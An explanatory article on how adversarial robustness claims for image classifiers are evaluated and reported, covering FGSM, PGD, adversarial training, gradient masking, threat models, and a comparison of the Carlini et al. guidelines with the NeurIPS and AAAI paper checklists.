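# Reporting Checklists for Claims of Improved Adversarial Robustness

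## How a robustness claim is made and why it can be wrong

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and output a label such as "dog" or "truck". An attacker can usually make an ordinary classifier output a wrong label by changing each pixel by an amount too small to see. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed many training methods meant to prevent this.

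A paper that proposes a new defence usually claims that its model classifies a higher percentage of test images correctly under attack than earlier models did. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect. In response to these failures, researchers have published guidelines for testing robustness, and conferences have added reporting forms.

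### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, labeled the result a gibbon. The noise changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Surveys such as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) still reprint the images.

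The noise looks random but is not. A classifier has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and calculus gives the gradient of that loss: for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error, and how strongly. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

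Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large one. If a unit in the network adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, then n changes of size ε, all pushing the sum the same way, shift it by εmn. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 inputs.

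The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Most papers measure it in the ℓ∞ norm, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied remedy is to train the model on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with their one-step attack, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then stated the goal of training as a min-max problem:

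$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

In the formula, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change δ that makes the loss as large as possible for a given image and model. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses parameters θ that keep the average of those worst losses small over the data distribution 𝒟. A model that brought this average close to zero would resist every allowed change, including changes nobody has thought to try.

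For a modern network, though, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at reasonable cost. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes a single step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)) \right)$$

where f with parameters θ is the model, xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. Take a pixel with value 100, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The pixel may end anywhere from 92 to 108. PGD usually begins at a random point in that range, say 97. If the gradient keeps favouring a brighter pixel, the value climbs through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would reach 109, so the projection returns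 it to 108, where it stays. At every step the attack computes the gradient afresh, because the harmful direction at the new image may differ from the one at the old image.

For each batch of images, the training loop runs PGD against the current model, replaces the images with their attacked versions, and adjusts the parameters to classify those correctly. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, the same numbers as in the example above.

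The argument's weak point is its assumption that PGD comes close to the true inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this assumption by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also conceded that there might be isolated points with far higher loss that PGD does not find.

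### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Papers report the outcome as two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calculates robust accuracy as the number of correctly classified images that the attack fails to turn into adversarial examples, divided by the total number of test images. An image that the model misclassifies before the attack therefore counts as a failure, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

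*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard for these numbers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the 98 models in that category averaged 87.49% and 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reached 99.5% on clean images, so robust training lowers clean accuracy, and a paper that reported only robust accuracy would leave out this loss.

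### Why the measured number is only an upper bound

Clean accuracy depends on the model and the test set, while robust accuracy, as papers measure it, also depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that a single CIFAR-10 model had 87.3% clean accuracy, 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

A robustness evaluation is meant to measure true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no allowed change leads to a misclassification. A successful attack on an image proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists within the budget, because the attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts every image on which the attack failed, so it is always at least as high as the true value.

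Suppose a model classifies 85 of 100 test images correctly. A weak attack fools it on 25 of those 85, so the paper reports a robust accuracy of 60%. Someone else then runs a stronger attack with the same perturbation budget and fools the model on 50 of the 85, leaving 35. At least 25 of the 60 images counted as robust therefore had adversarial examples that the weak attack missed. The true robust accuracy is at most 35%, and a still stronger attack might lower the measured figure to 20%.

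This matters even more when a paper claims an improvement. Suppose an older method still classifies 45 of 100 images correctly under the strong attack, and its reported accuracy is 45%. The new method looks 15 points better because of the 60% reported above, but it is 10 points worse under the same strong attack.

A larger test set does not correct the error caused by a weak attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, in terms of risk, meaning average loss. In ordinary testing, the loss on held-out images is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new ones. It may be too high or too low, but the error shrinks with more images. The loss under a particular attack has another source of error, because the attack may fall short of the worst case but can never exceed it. Any shortfall biases the estimate towards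 making the model look safe, and adding images does not remove that bias. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true worst-case risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

Readers cannot correct for overestimated robustness by subtracting a few points from every claim, because the size of the error varies widely. When Uesato and colleagues tested published defences with stronger attacks, the accuracy of a denoising defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% to 0%. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, at 47%, barely changed. The denoising defence had the higher figure before the stronger attack, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the datasets and attack budgets differed. Overestimates are also common. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse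 Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested more than 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Almost every model scored below its published figure, 13 of them by more than ten points.

A mathematical proof would give a lower bound on robust accuracy, since it guarantees that no allowed change can fool the model on the images it covers. But Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs mostly worked for networks designed with proof in mind, and that the robustness they could certify was often far smaller than what the best unproven defences appeared to have. Most claims therefore rest on attacks that failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence's designers have to show that no attack can work, while a single working attack is enough to refute them.

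### Gradient masking

Some attacks are weak because they are badly configured, for example with too few steps or a poor step size. Others are weak because of the model. PGD follows the model's gradients, so if these don't lead to the adversarial examples that exist, PGD fails however long it runs. This problem is called gradient masking. An attack that finds its direction another way, for example by repeatedly querying the model and observing how its output changes, may still find adversarial examples.

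Large class scores alone can make gradient-based attacks such as PGD fail. A classifier produces a raw score for each class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes and scores of 5 and 3, the first class gets a probability of about 0.88, and the usual training loss (cross-entropy) has a usable gradient. Multiplying both scores by 100 does not change which class scores higher on any image, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the first class's probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and a PGD step computed from a zero gradient does not change the image. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in roughly this condition. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel, and PGD was largely ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant.

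This problem still occurs in recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, reports that an iterative attack on the same kind of loss left a classifier with 16% accuracy even when the budget covered the full range of every pixel. That budget lets an attacker replace the image with any other image, so the true accuracy under attack is 0%.

Adversarial training can produce gradient masking unintentionally. It replaces the inner maximum in the min-max formula with the output of an attack that uses the gradients of the model being trained. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that, with one-step attacks, the model can then reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change does much harm. Or it can curve its loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the gradient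 there points in a poor direction and the attack produces weak examples that are easy to classify. The training procedure measures only the loss, which is low in both cases.

They then found the second outcome in a large ImageNet model that other researchers had trained this way. A one-step attack using the model's own gradients caused errors on 26.6% of test images, while perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%, so an attacker with no access to the model's internals did better than one with full access. Mądry and colleagues similarly found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no robustness against PGD.

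Training with a multi-step attack makes this less likely but does not rule it out. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that penalises the model when its outputs on the clean and the attacked image differ. They compared two training runs on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The runs had identical settings except for the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

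| | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

Anyone who chose between these models by clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would pick the second, which is about half as robust as the first under the better test. At these settings, 7 out of 10 runs showed signs of masking. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size (the number of images per training update), no runs did.

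### Reproducible and correct

The reproducibility of a robustness result is easy to confuse with its correctness. A result is reproducible if others who repeat the test get the same number, and correct if that number reflects how robust the model is.

The published result for PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, was reproducible but overstated the defence's robustness. Uesato and colleagues repeated the original evaluation on CIFAR-10 under slightly standardised conditions and got 75% accuracy, close to the published figure, so a reviewer who reran only that test would have confirmed the claim. They then used a stronger attack, which reduced accuracy to below 10%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% with a different technique.

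The imaginary model with 60 survivors is in the same position. Anyone with the same saved weights, attack code and random seed can reproduce the 60% figure, even though the true figure is no higher than 35%. Conversely, a team may attack its own model as hard as anyone could and report an accurate 35%, but release too little for anyone else to check it.

Carlini and colleagues argue for releasing code and trained models because even careful evaluations can contain subtle flaws, and release makes it much more likely that someone else will analyse the defence. This only helps if that person tries a different attack, because running the weak one again will just produce the same 60%.

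## Which documents set the requirements

Two groups have written down what a robustness paper should report. Researchers who specialise in breaking defences publish detailed evaluation guidelines, which authors are free to ignore. Conference organisers publish checklists that authors must complete when they submit a paper, but the questions are general because the checklists cover every topic in machine learning.

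### Three robustness guidelines

The three sets of guidelines on adversarial examples appeared in 2018 and early 2019. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, contributed to all of them.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model. Seven of the defences seemed strong because of gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The paper's closing discussion sets out their requirements as three pieces of advice, and they acknowledge that other researchers had given much of it before.

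Athalye and colleagues begin with the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. Because earlier papers had used terms such as "white-box" and "grey-box" for slightly different situations, they recommend stating separately whether the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data and any randomness used at test time, and whether the attacker can query the model. They think a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

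Athalye and colleagues also advise authors to make specific, testable claims. Their sample claim specifies 90% accuracy, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and an attacker with full white-box access, so anyone can refute it by pushing accuracy below 90% under those conditions. A bare statement that a method "improves robustness" is not testable, because it specifies neither the attacker nor the size of the improvement. To make a claim testable, authors must also specify the defence completely, including all its hyperparameters (the settings that training does not learn). Athalye and colleagues consider releasing the source code and a trained model perhaps the most useful way to do this. Four of the nine defences had complete public code when they wrote.

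Finally, Athalye and colleagues advise evaluating against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the specific defence. The attack has to come after the defence is fully specified, and if the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which researchers hold back until they have finished adjusting the model.

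*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) is a web page of practical advice based on a conference talk. Carlini treats an attack aimed at the specific defence as a prerequisite, and considers an evaluation without one fundamentally flawed even if it follows all the other advice. He gives the example of a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, which an attacker breaks by shifting the letters back. If the designer changes the shift to 14, they can correctly claim that the known attack no longer works, but the new cipher is as weak as the old one because the attacker only has to change one number. Similarly, a defence that stops every published attack may do no more than break those particular attacks. Carlini estimated that well over half of the 200 or more defence papers then online had already done that much.

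The rest of his page is more concrete than the 2018 paper. He recommends at least 1,000 attack iterations, at least ten random starting points, attacks that do not use gradients, and five checks on whether the attacks are working. He also objects to comparing a new defence's accuracy under old, fixed attacks with an older defence's accuracy under attacks designed to break it, which he calls the most common comparison in the literature. But the page has no item on releasing code, reporting clean accuracy or writing down a threat model. Carlini has since added a banner in which he calls the advice out of date and refers readers to the 2019 paper.

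### The 2019 checklist

That paper is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* by Carlini and colleagues, which contains the field's most detailed checklist. Its nine authors include people who break defences and people who build them, such as Ian Goodfellow and Aleksander Mądry, whose work on adversarial training the previous section described. The checklist has 25 main items in three tiers, and most items include more specific checks.

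The top tier covers "common severe flaws". An evaluation that gets any of these items wrong, the authors write, probably has fundamental flaws that nobody can repair afterwards. The nine items are:

- Do not follow the list mindlessly.
- State a precise threat model, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Perform adaptive attacks against the full defence, from input to output.
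- Release trained models and source code, with an installation guide and a one-line script that classifies an input.
- Report clean accuracy.
- Run basic sanity tests, for example that attacks succeed more often when the budget grows.
- Plot the attack's success rate against the budget, up to the point where the attack always succeeds.
- Check that adaptive attacks do better than any other kind, comparing them image by image.
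- Describe the attacks, including all their hyperparameters.

The "common pitfalls" tier also has nine items, and many apply only to certain types of defence. If a defence makes random choices when it classifies an image, the attack has to average over those choices. If part of a defence has no usable gradient, the attack needs a differentiable substitute for it. Other items apply to almost any paper. Authors should try attacks that differ from one another, check that doubling the number of iterations does not help the attacker, and compare their results with earlier defences, using each earlier defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack rather than the accuracy its designers first published.

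The "special-case" tier has seven items, such as testing a defence on data other than images, or trying a newly invented attack on defences that others have already broken. Carlini and colleagues admit that the sorting is rough. This tier also includes the advice to count an image as robust only if every attack on it failed. That rule determines the headline figure of any paper that uses more than one attack, although Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same number.

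Some of the advice limits what critics can count as a refutation. A precise threat model exposes careless claims, but it also protects careful authors from criticism based on attacks outside that model. For example, if a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes up to a stated size, an attack that uses larger changes, or measures them in another norm, may reveal something useful but does not refute the claim.

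Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to use the list as a pass mark, because its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They write that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences known at the time did not, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model. They compiled the list from experience, and for every item they knew of several broken evaluations in which following the advice would have revealed the flaw. A missed item is therefore a reason to look more closely at a paper, but satisfying every item shows only that the paper avoided the mistakes people had noticed by February 2019.

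This warning is hard to reconcile with the description of the top tier, because if the items are not necessary, missing one can't in itself ruin an evaluation. The conflict arises because the tier contains two kinds of requirement. Adaptive attacks and sanity tests affect whether the reported number is right, while releasing code affects whether other people can check it. A team that attacks its own model thoroughly but keeps its code private has missed one of the severe-flaw items and may still have published an accurate figure. The authors allow for such cases by adding that anyone who deliberately departs from the advice may wish to justify it.

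Carlini and colleagues also expected the common flaws to change over time. They called the list a living document and promised to update it periodically through a public repository. The repository's changelog has two entries, the first version and an explanation of the author order added two days later. So the list predates AutoAttack and RobustBench, both from 2020, which now supply the standard test and the standard leaderboard. It gives no guidance on either beyond a general warning that existing attacks at their default settings are not enough, however strong they are.

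### The NeurIPS form

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and folded it into a broader paper checklist two years later. NeurIPS (2021) developed the broader version with input from dozens of researchers and from experts in AI ethics, and says most of its questions concern transparency, meaning whether a paper includes a given piece of information. Carlini and colleagues' list is instead meant to uncover mistakes in an evaluation.

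The 2026 form has 16 questions. Several deal with ethics, licences, research on human participants and the use of language models. The ones that matter most for a robustness claim are these, as NeurIPS words or explains them:

- **Claims:** do the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope?
- **Limitations:** does the paper discuss them, including strong assumptions and results that rest on only a few datasets or runs?
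- **Reproducibility:** does the paper give other researchers some reasonable way to reproduce or verify its main results?
- **Code and data:** are they available, with the exact command needed to reproduce the results?
- **Experimental details:** does the paper specify the data splits and hyperparameters, and how the authors chose them?
- **Statistical significance:** does the paper report error bars or something equivalent, and explain what variation they capture?
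- **Computing resources:** how much did each experiment need, and did the whole project use more than the paper's experiments account for?

Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A". "N/A" can mean either that a question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available. The NeurIPS 2026 submission template instructs authors to justify every answer, even "N/A", in one or two sentences. The justification is optional in the guidance on the conference website, as it was in 2021. Authors see the stricter instruction as they write, because they fill in the template.

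The NeurIPS organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Otherwise the answers go to the reviewers, the area chairs and senior area chairs who oversee them, and the ethics reviewers. An accepted paper appears with the final version of its checklist, so readers of a robustness paper from a recent NeurIPS can find the authors' answers at the end of the file.

According to the template, a "No" is generally not grounds for rejection if the authors give a proper reason. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not take a "No" well on two questions: whether the claims match the paper's contributions, and, for papers with experiments, whether the paper discloses enough to reproduce the main results. A "No" on code is explicitly acceptable, and reviewers cannot reject a paper merely for leaving code out unless it is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. The website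 gives proprietary code as an example of an acceptable reason.

For a new robust training method, this means that authors can publish at NeurIPS without releasing code or a checkpoint (the saved weights of a trained model), provided they describe the method clearly enough for others to train a model themselves. Carlini and colleagues list the same omission among the severe flaws. The standards differ because a conference has to accommodate companies that cannot publish their code, while Carlini and colleagues care mainly about whether outsiders can attack the model. NeurIPS's acceptance of a "No" on code is therefore not a judgement that releasing code matters little for a robustness claim.

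Reviewers also have some freedom in how they use the answers. Under the template, they will be asked to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but the reviewer handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) only invites them to "feel free" to use it as a tool. The handbook also tells reviewers that they do not have to read supplementary material, while authors may put the evidence for a "Yes" in an appendix if they point to the right section. An author can thus answer "Yes" to the question on experimental details, put the attack's step size and number of iterations in an appendix, and have the paper accepted without any reviewer having looked at them. The template tells authors to put experiments critical to the main claims in the paper itself, which should limit the problem for the central attack results, but not for the attack settings.

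### Forms at other conferences

AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, also has a reproducibility form. According to the *AAAI-26 Reproduction Checklist Template*, an unofficial copy of the conference's materials, authors for the 2026 conference answer "yes" if the information is in the paper or in a technical appendix that the main paper explicitly refers to. They can explain their answers in a separate section at the end of the appendix. Requiring an explicit reference is useful because readers of the main text at least learn that the information exists.

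A completed *Reproducibility Checklist* (2025), which appears to follow AAAI's form, has more demanding questions on statistics than the NeurIPS form. Its authors confirm that they state the number of algorithm runs behind each result, report a measure of variation as well as an average, and judge any improvement with an appropriate statistical test. The form's example is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results, such as two methods' scores on the same datasets, without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. Most robustness papers claim an improvement over earlier methods, so the question about statistical tests applies directly to them.

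Other venues vary in strictness. IJCAI, another general artificial intelligence conference, publishes a 2026 checklist that authors and reviewers can use to judge whether results are reproducible, but it does not expect authors to submit it. Reviewers can still label a paper irreproducible, for instance when key details are missing and the authors give no explanation. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences on language processing, requires a section reference for each "Yes" and a justification or the missing information for each "No". The organisers reject without review any submission that systematically leaves these out. This is stricter than rejecting papers only when the form is missing, but it still does not penalise the answer "No" itself.

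ICML, ICLR, CVPR (the main computer vision conference) and the security conferences set their own rules, so a reader cannot infer from NeurIPS or AAAI practice what authors had to declare at these conferences. Some security conferences also offer artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check that a paper's code is available, runs and reproduces its results. This is an outside check, unlike a checklist, which authors fill in themselves.

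### The documents compared

The table compares the three robustness guidelines with the 2026 NeurIPS form. "Severe" means the item is in the severe-flaws tier of the 2019 list.

| Item | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Carlini, 2018 | Carlini and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Yes | No separate item | Severe | No |
| Adaptive attack | Yes | Yes, as a prerequisite | Severe | No |
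| Sanity checks | Five warning signs | Five checks | Severe | No |
| Clean accuracy | No | No | Severe | No |
| Attack settings | No; only the defence's settings | Recommends values, not reporting | Severe | Only under general experimental details |
| Code | Recommended | No | Severe | Yes, but "No" is acceptable |
| Checkpoints | Recommended | No | Severe | One of several ways to allow verification |
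| Number of training runs | No | No | No | No direct question |
| Error bars | No | No | No | Yes, but "No" is acceptable with a reason |

The NeurIPS column is empty in the rows for the robustness guidelines' strongest requirements, and the 2019 list covers every row except the last two. The wording of the documents confirms both gaps.

### Attacks in the NeurIPS form

None of the 16 questions in the NeurIPS checklist concerns the strength of an attack, the attacker's knowledge or the perturbation budget. The guidance mentions attacks once, under the question on broader impacts, where it suggests that authors might reduce potential harm by "providing defenses in addition to attacks". This advice applies to authors who publish attacks, and the guidance doesn't advise those who publish a defence to attack it.

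Suppose the designers of the imaginary model from the previous section submit it to NeurIPS, reporting 60% robust accuracy after a weak attack although a stronger one leaves 35%. The abstract and the experiments both give 60%, so the designers can answer "Yes" to the question about claims. They release the code, the checkpoint and the exact command, and list every setting of the training procedure and the weak attack. They also train five models and report a small error bar around the average. All these answers are honest, but the reported figure is still far too high. A statistical test of the kind in the AAAI-style form would not help either, since it would only show that 60% is significantly better than the older method's 45%.

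The limitations question comes closest to catching the error. NeurIPS tells authors to point out strong assumptions and consider how reality might violate them. A robustness figure rests on the strong assumption that the attack came close to the worst case, and a careful author could discuss that here. But the guidance gives statistical independence, noiseless settings and approximations that hold only locally as examples, and these are unlikely to prompt an author to think of a stronger attack.

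The NeurIPS form could include a question on adaptive attacks, even though the conference receives papers on every part of machine learning and most of them involve no attacker. The form already has questions that apply to few papers, such as those on research with human participants, and everyone else answers "N/A". As things stand, a robustness paper gets this scrutiny only if one of its reviewers knows the specialist guidelines, which Carlini and colleagues intended reviewers to use.

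### Training runs in the robustness guidelines

The 2019 list has several items on randomness, but they concern the attack or the defence's behaviour at test time. It recommends starting the attack from random points, trying 10,000 or more samples of random noise on each image, and averaging over any random choices the defence makes while classifying, all of which can be done with one trained model. Neither the list, the 2018 web page nor the closing advice of Athalye and colleagues recommends retraining the model with a different seed or reporting how much the result varies between training runs.

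The omission probably arose because Carlini and colleagues compiled the list from mistakes that had invalidated published defences, and those mistakes were often very large. When a stronger attack reduces a model's accuracy to zero, nobody needs a second training run to see that the claim was wrong. Variation between runs matters more for a claim that a new training method beats an older one by a point or two, because changing the seed could make that much difference. The variation is not always small, as the two TRADES runs in the previous section showed.

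The NeurIPS question on error bars only partly fills this gap. In 2021, NeurIPS gave the example of error bars "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". The 2026 question no longer mentions the seed. Authors can answer "Yes" if they report suitable error bars for their main experiments and state which source of variation the bars capture. The guidance lists several possible sources, including the train/test split, model initialisation and the random drawing of some parameter. A team that trains one model, attacks it from ten random starting points and reports the spread could therefore answer "Yes", even though its error bars would not show how the results might change if the model were trained again.

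Authors can also answer "No" and give a reason. The NeurIPS instructions' example of a proper reason is that error bars "would be too computationally expensive". This applies well to adversarial training. With seven PGD steps, each training update needs eight gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training, so every additional run takes much more compute.

The AAAI-style form has the most direct question about the number of runs. Authors must confirm that they state how many runs are behind each result, but a paper that truthfully reports a single run meets this requirement.

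## Stating the threat model

Every robustness claim concerns a particular attacker, which the threat model describes. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without it a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If the claim is only that "our model is robust to attacks", the model's designers can dismiss any successful attack as not the kind they meant, and a critic can break the model by painting over the whole image.

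*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) includes the timing of the attack in the threat model, along with the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. Some attackers corrupt the training data, while others alter inputs to a trained model. Papers on robust training are nearly always about the second kind, but few readers outside the field would assume so.

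### The attacker's goal

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one. With ten classes, an untargeted attack on an image can succeed with any of nine labels, so robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim.

Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, with a random target label for each image. Some ImageNet classes are so similar that an untargeted success means little, such as when a model mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman. Forcing a random label is harder, so success is more convincing evidence that an attack works. But targeted attacks are also easier for a model to resist, so a paper that reports only targeted attacks has tested its defense less strictly.

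Some applications need a narrower definition of the attacker's goal. Someone who writes malware wants a detector to label it harmless and gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program, so the threat model can ignore that second kind of error.

The attacker's goal is also distinct from the attack technique. AutoAttack includes an attack that targets specific wrong classes, although any misclassification counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues found that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack, even when the attacker would accept any wrong class.

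### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker, unlike a white-box one, cannot look inside the model. Black-box attackers differ in how many queries they can make, whether they see the probability of every class or just the top label, and whether they have the training data. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker with the same goal and budget, but the reverse does not hold. RobustBench assumes white-box access throughout, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes white-box attacks as the focus of rigorous evaluation.

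In their 2019 paper, Carlini and colleagues base their advice on Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. They apply the rule to black-box threat models too, since they consider it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret. They also see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner tested some defences against such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that the defences failed even against someone unaware of them, and the 2019 paper discourages citing that work to justify this threat model.

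The principle does allow a small secret, like the key to a cipher, if the defender can easily replace it when it leaks and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system.

Suppose a defender adds one fixed, secret list of random numbers to the model's output scores. The attacker runs their own copy of the model on an image and gets scores of 5 and 3. The deployed system returns 5.7 and 2.6 for the same image. Subtracting the attacker's scores from the deployed system's scores reveals the secret numbers, 0.7 and −0.4, after a single query. Drawing new random numbers for every input is acceptable, because learning one draw does not help the attacker predict the next. The attacker may still know the distribution they come from.

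By these conditions, a model's weights are a poor choice of secret. Replacing them requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute for an adversarially trained network. Retraining also may not help much, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another trained separately on the same task.

An acceptable secret can also fail to protect the model. One of the ICLR 2018 defences enlarged each image to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed as computationally impossible a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues attacked over the whole distribution of choices and reduced the accuracy to 0%, without knowing which size or padding the defence would pick.

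A threat model also should not cap the attacker's computing time at a convenient level. Athalye and colleagues do not consider a defence more robust just because fooling it takes an attacker ten seconds instead of one.

### What the attacker may change

For images, authors usually limit the size of the change δ, the list of differences between the altered image and the original. The common measures are

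$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ0 measure counts how many values changed, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one value. Croce and colleagues set the RobustBench budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They took these budgets from earlier papers, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same.

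A change to an image can stay within the budget for one norm but exceed the budget for another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by half its range stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. Carlini and colleagues therefore call it meaningless to compare defences built for different norms.

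ε also needs a scale. A budget of 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255 is the same as 8/255, or about 0.031, on values from 0 to 1. Many training programs then standardise the values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is a quarter of the full range, a budget of 0.031 in standardised units is only about two brightness steps instead of eight. The ℓ2 norm is also ambiguous, because some papers report the total distance and others, including one by Athalye and colleagues, report an average over the image. On a CIFAR-10 image, a total of 0.5 is an average (root mean square) of about 0.009 per value.

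The valid input range also limits perturbations near its ends. A pixel at 250 with a budget of 8 can fall to 242 but rise only to 255, the maximum brightness.

### Why 0.031 is not 8/255

Many papers round the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (0.03137) to 0.031. Since 0.031 times 255 is 7.905, the rounded budget is about a tenth of a brightness step too small. Athalye and colleagues equate 0.031 with 8/256, which is 0.03125.

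RobustBench attaches a note to entries that use the smaller budget. In April 2026, 7 of the 99 rows on its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard carried the note "Uses ℓ∞ = 0.031 ≈ 7.9/255 instead of 8/255", which also appears on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. In their table of AutoAttack results, Croce and Hein also mark the models they tested at 0.031. But RobustBench ranks the models with this note alongside the others, so a reader who looks only at the ranking misses the difference.

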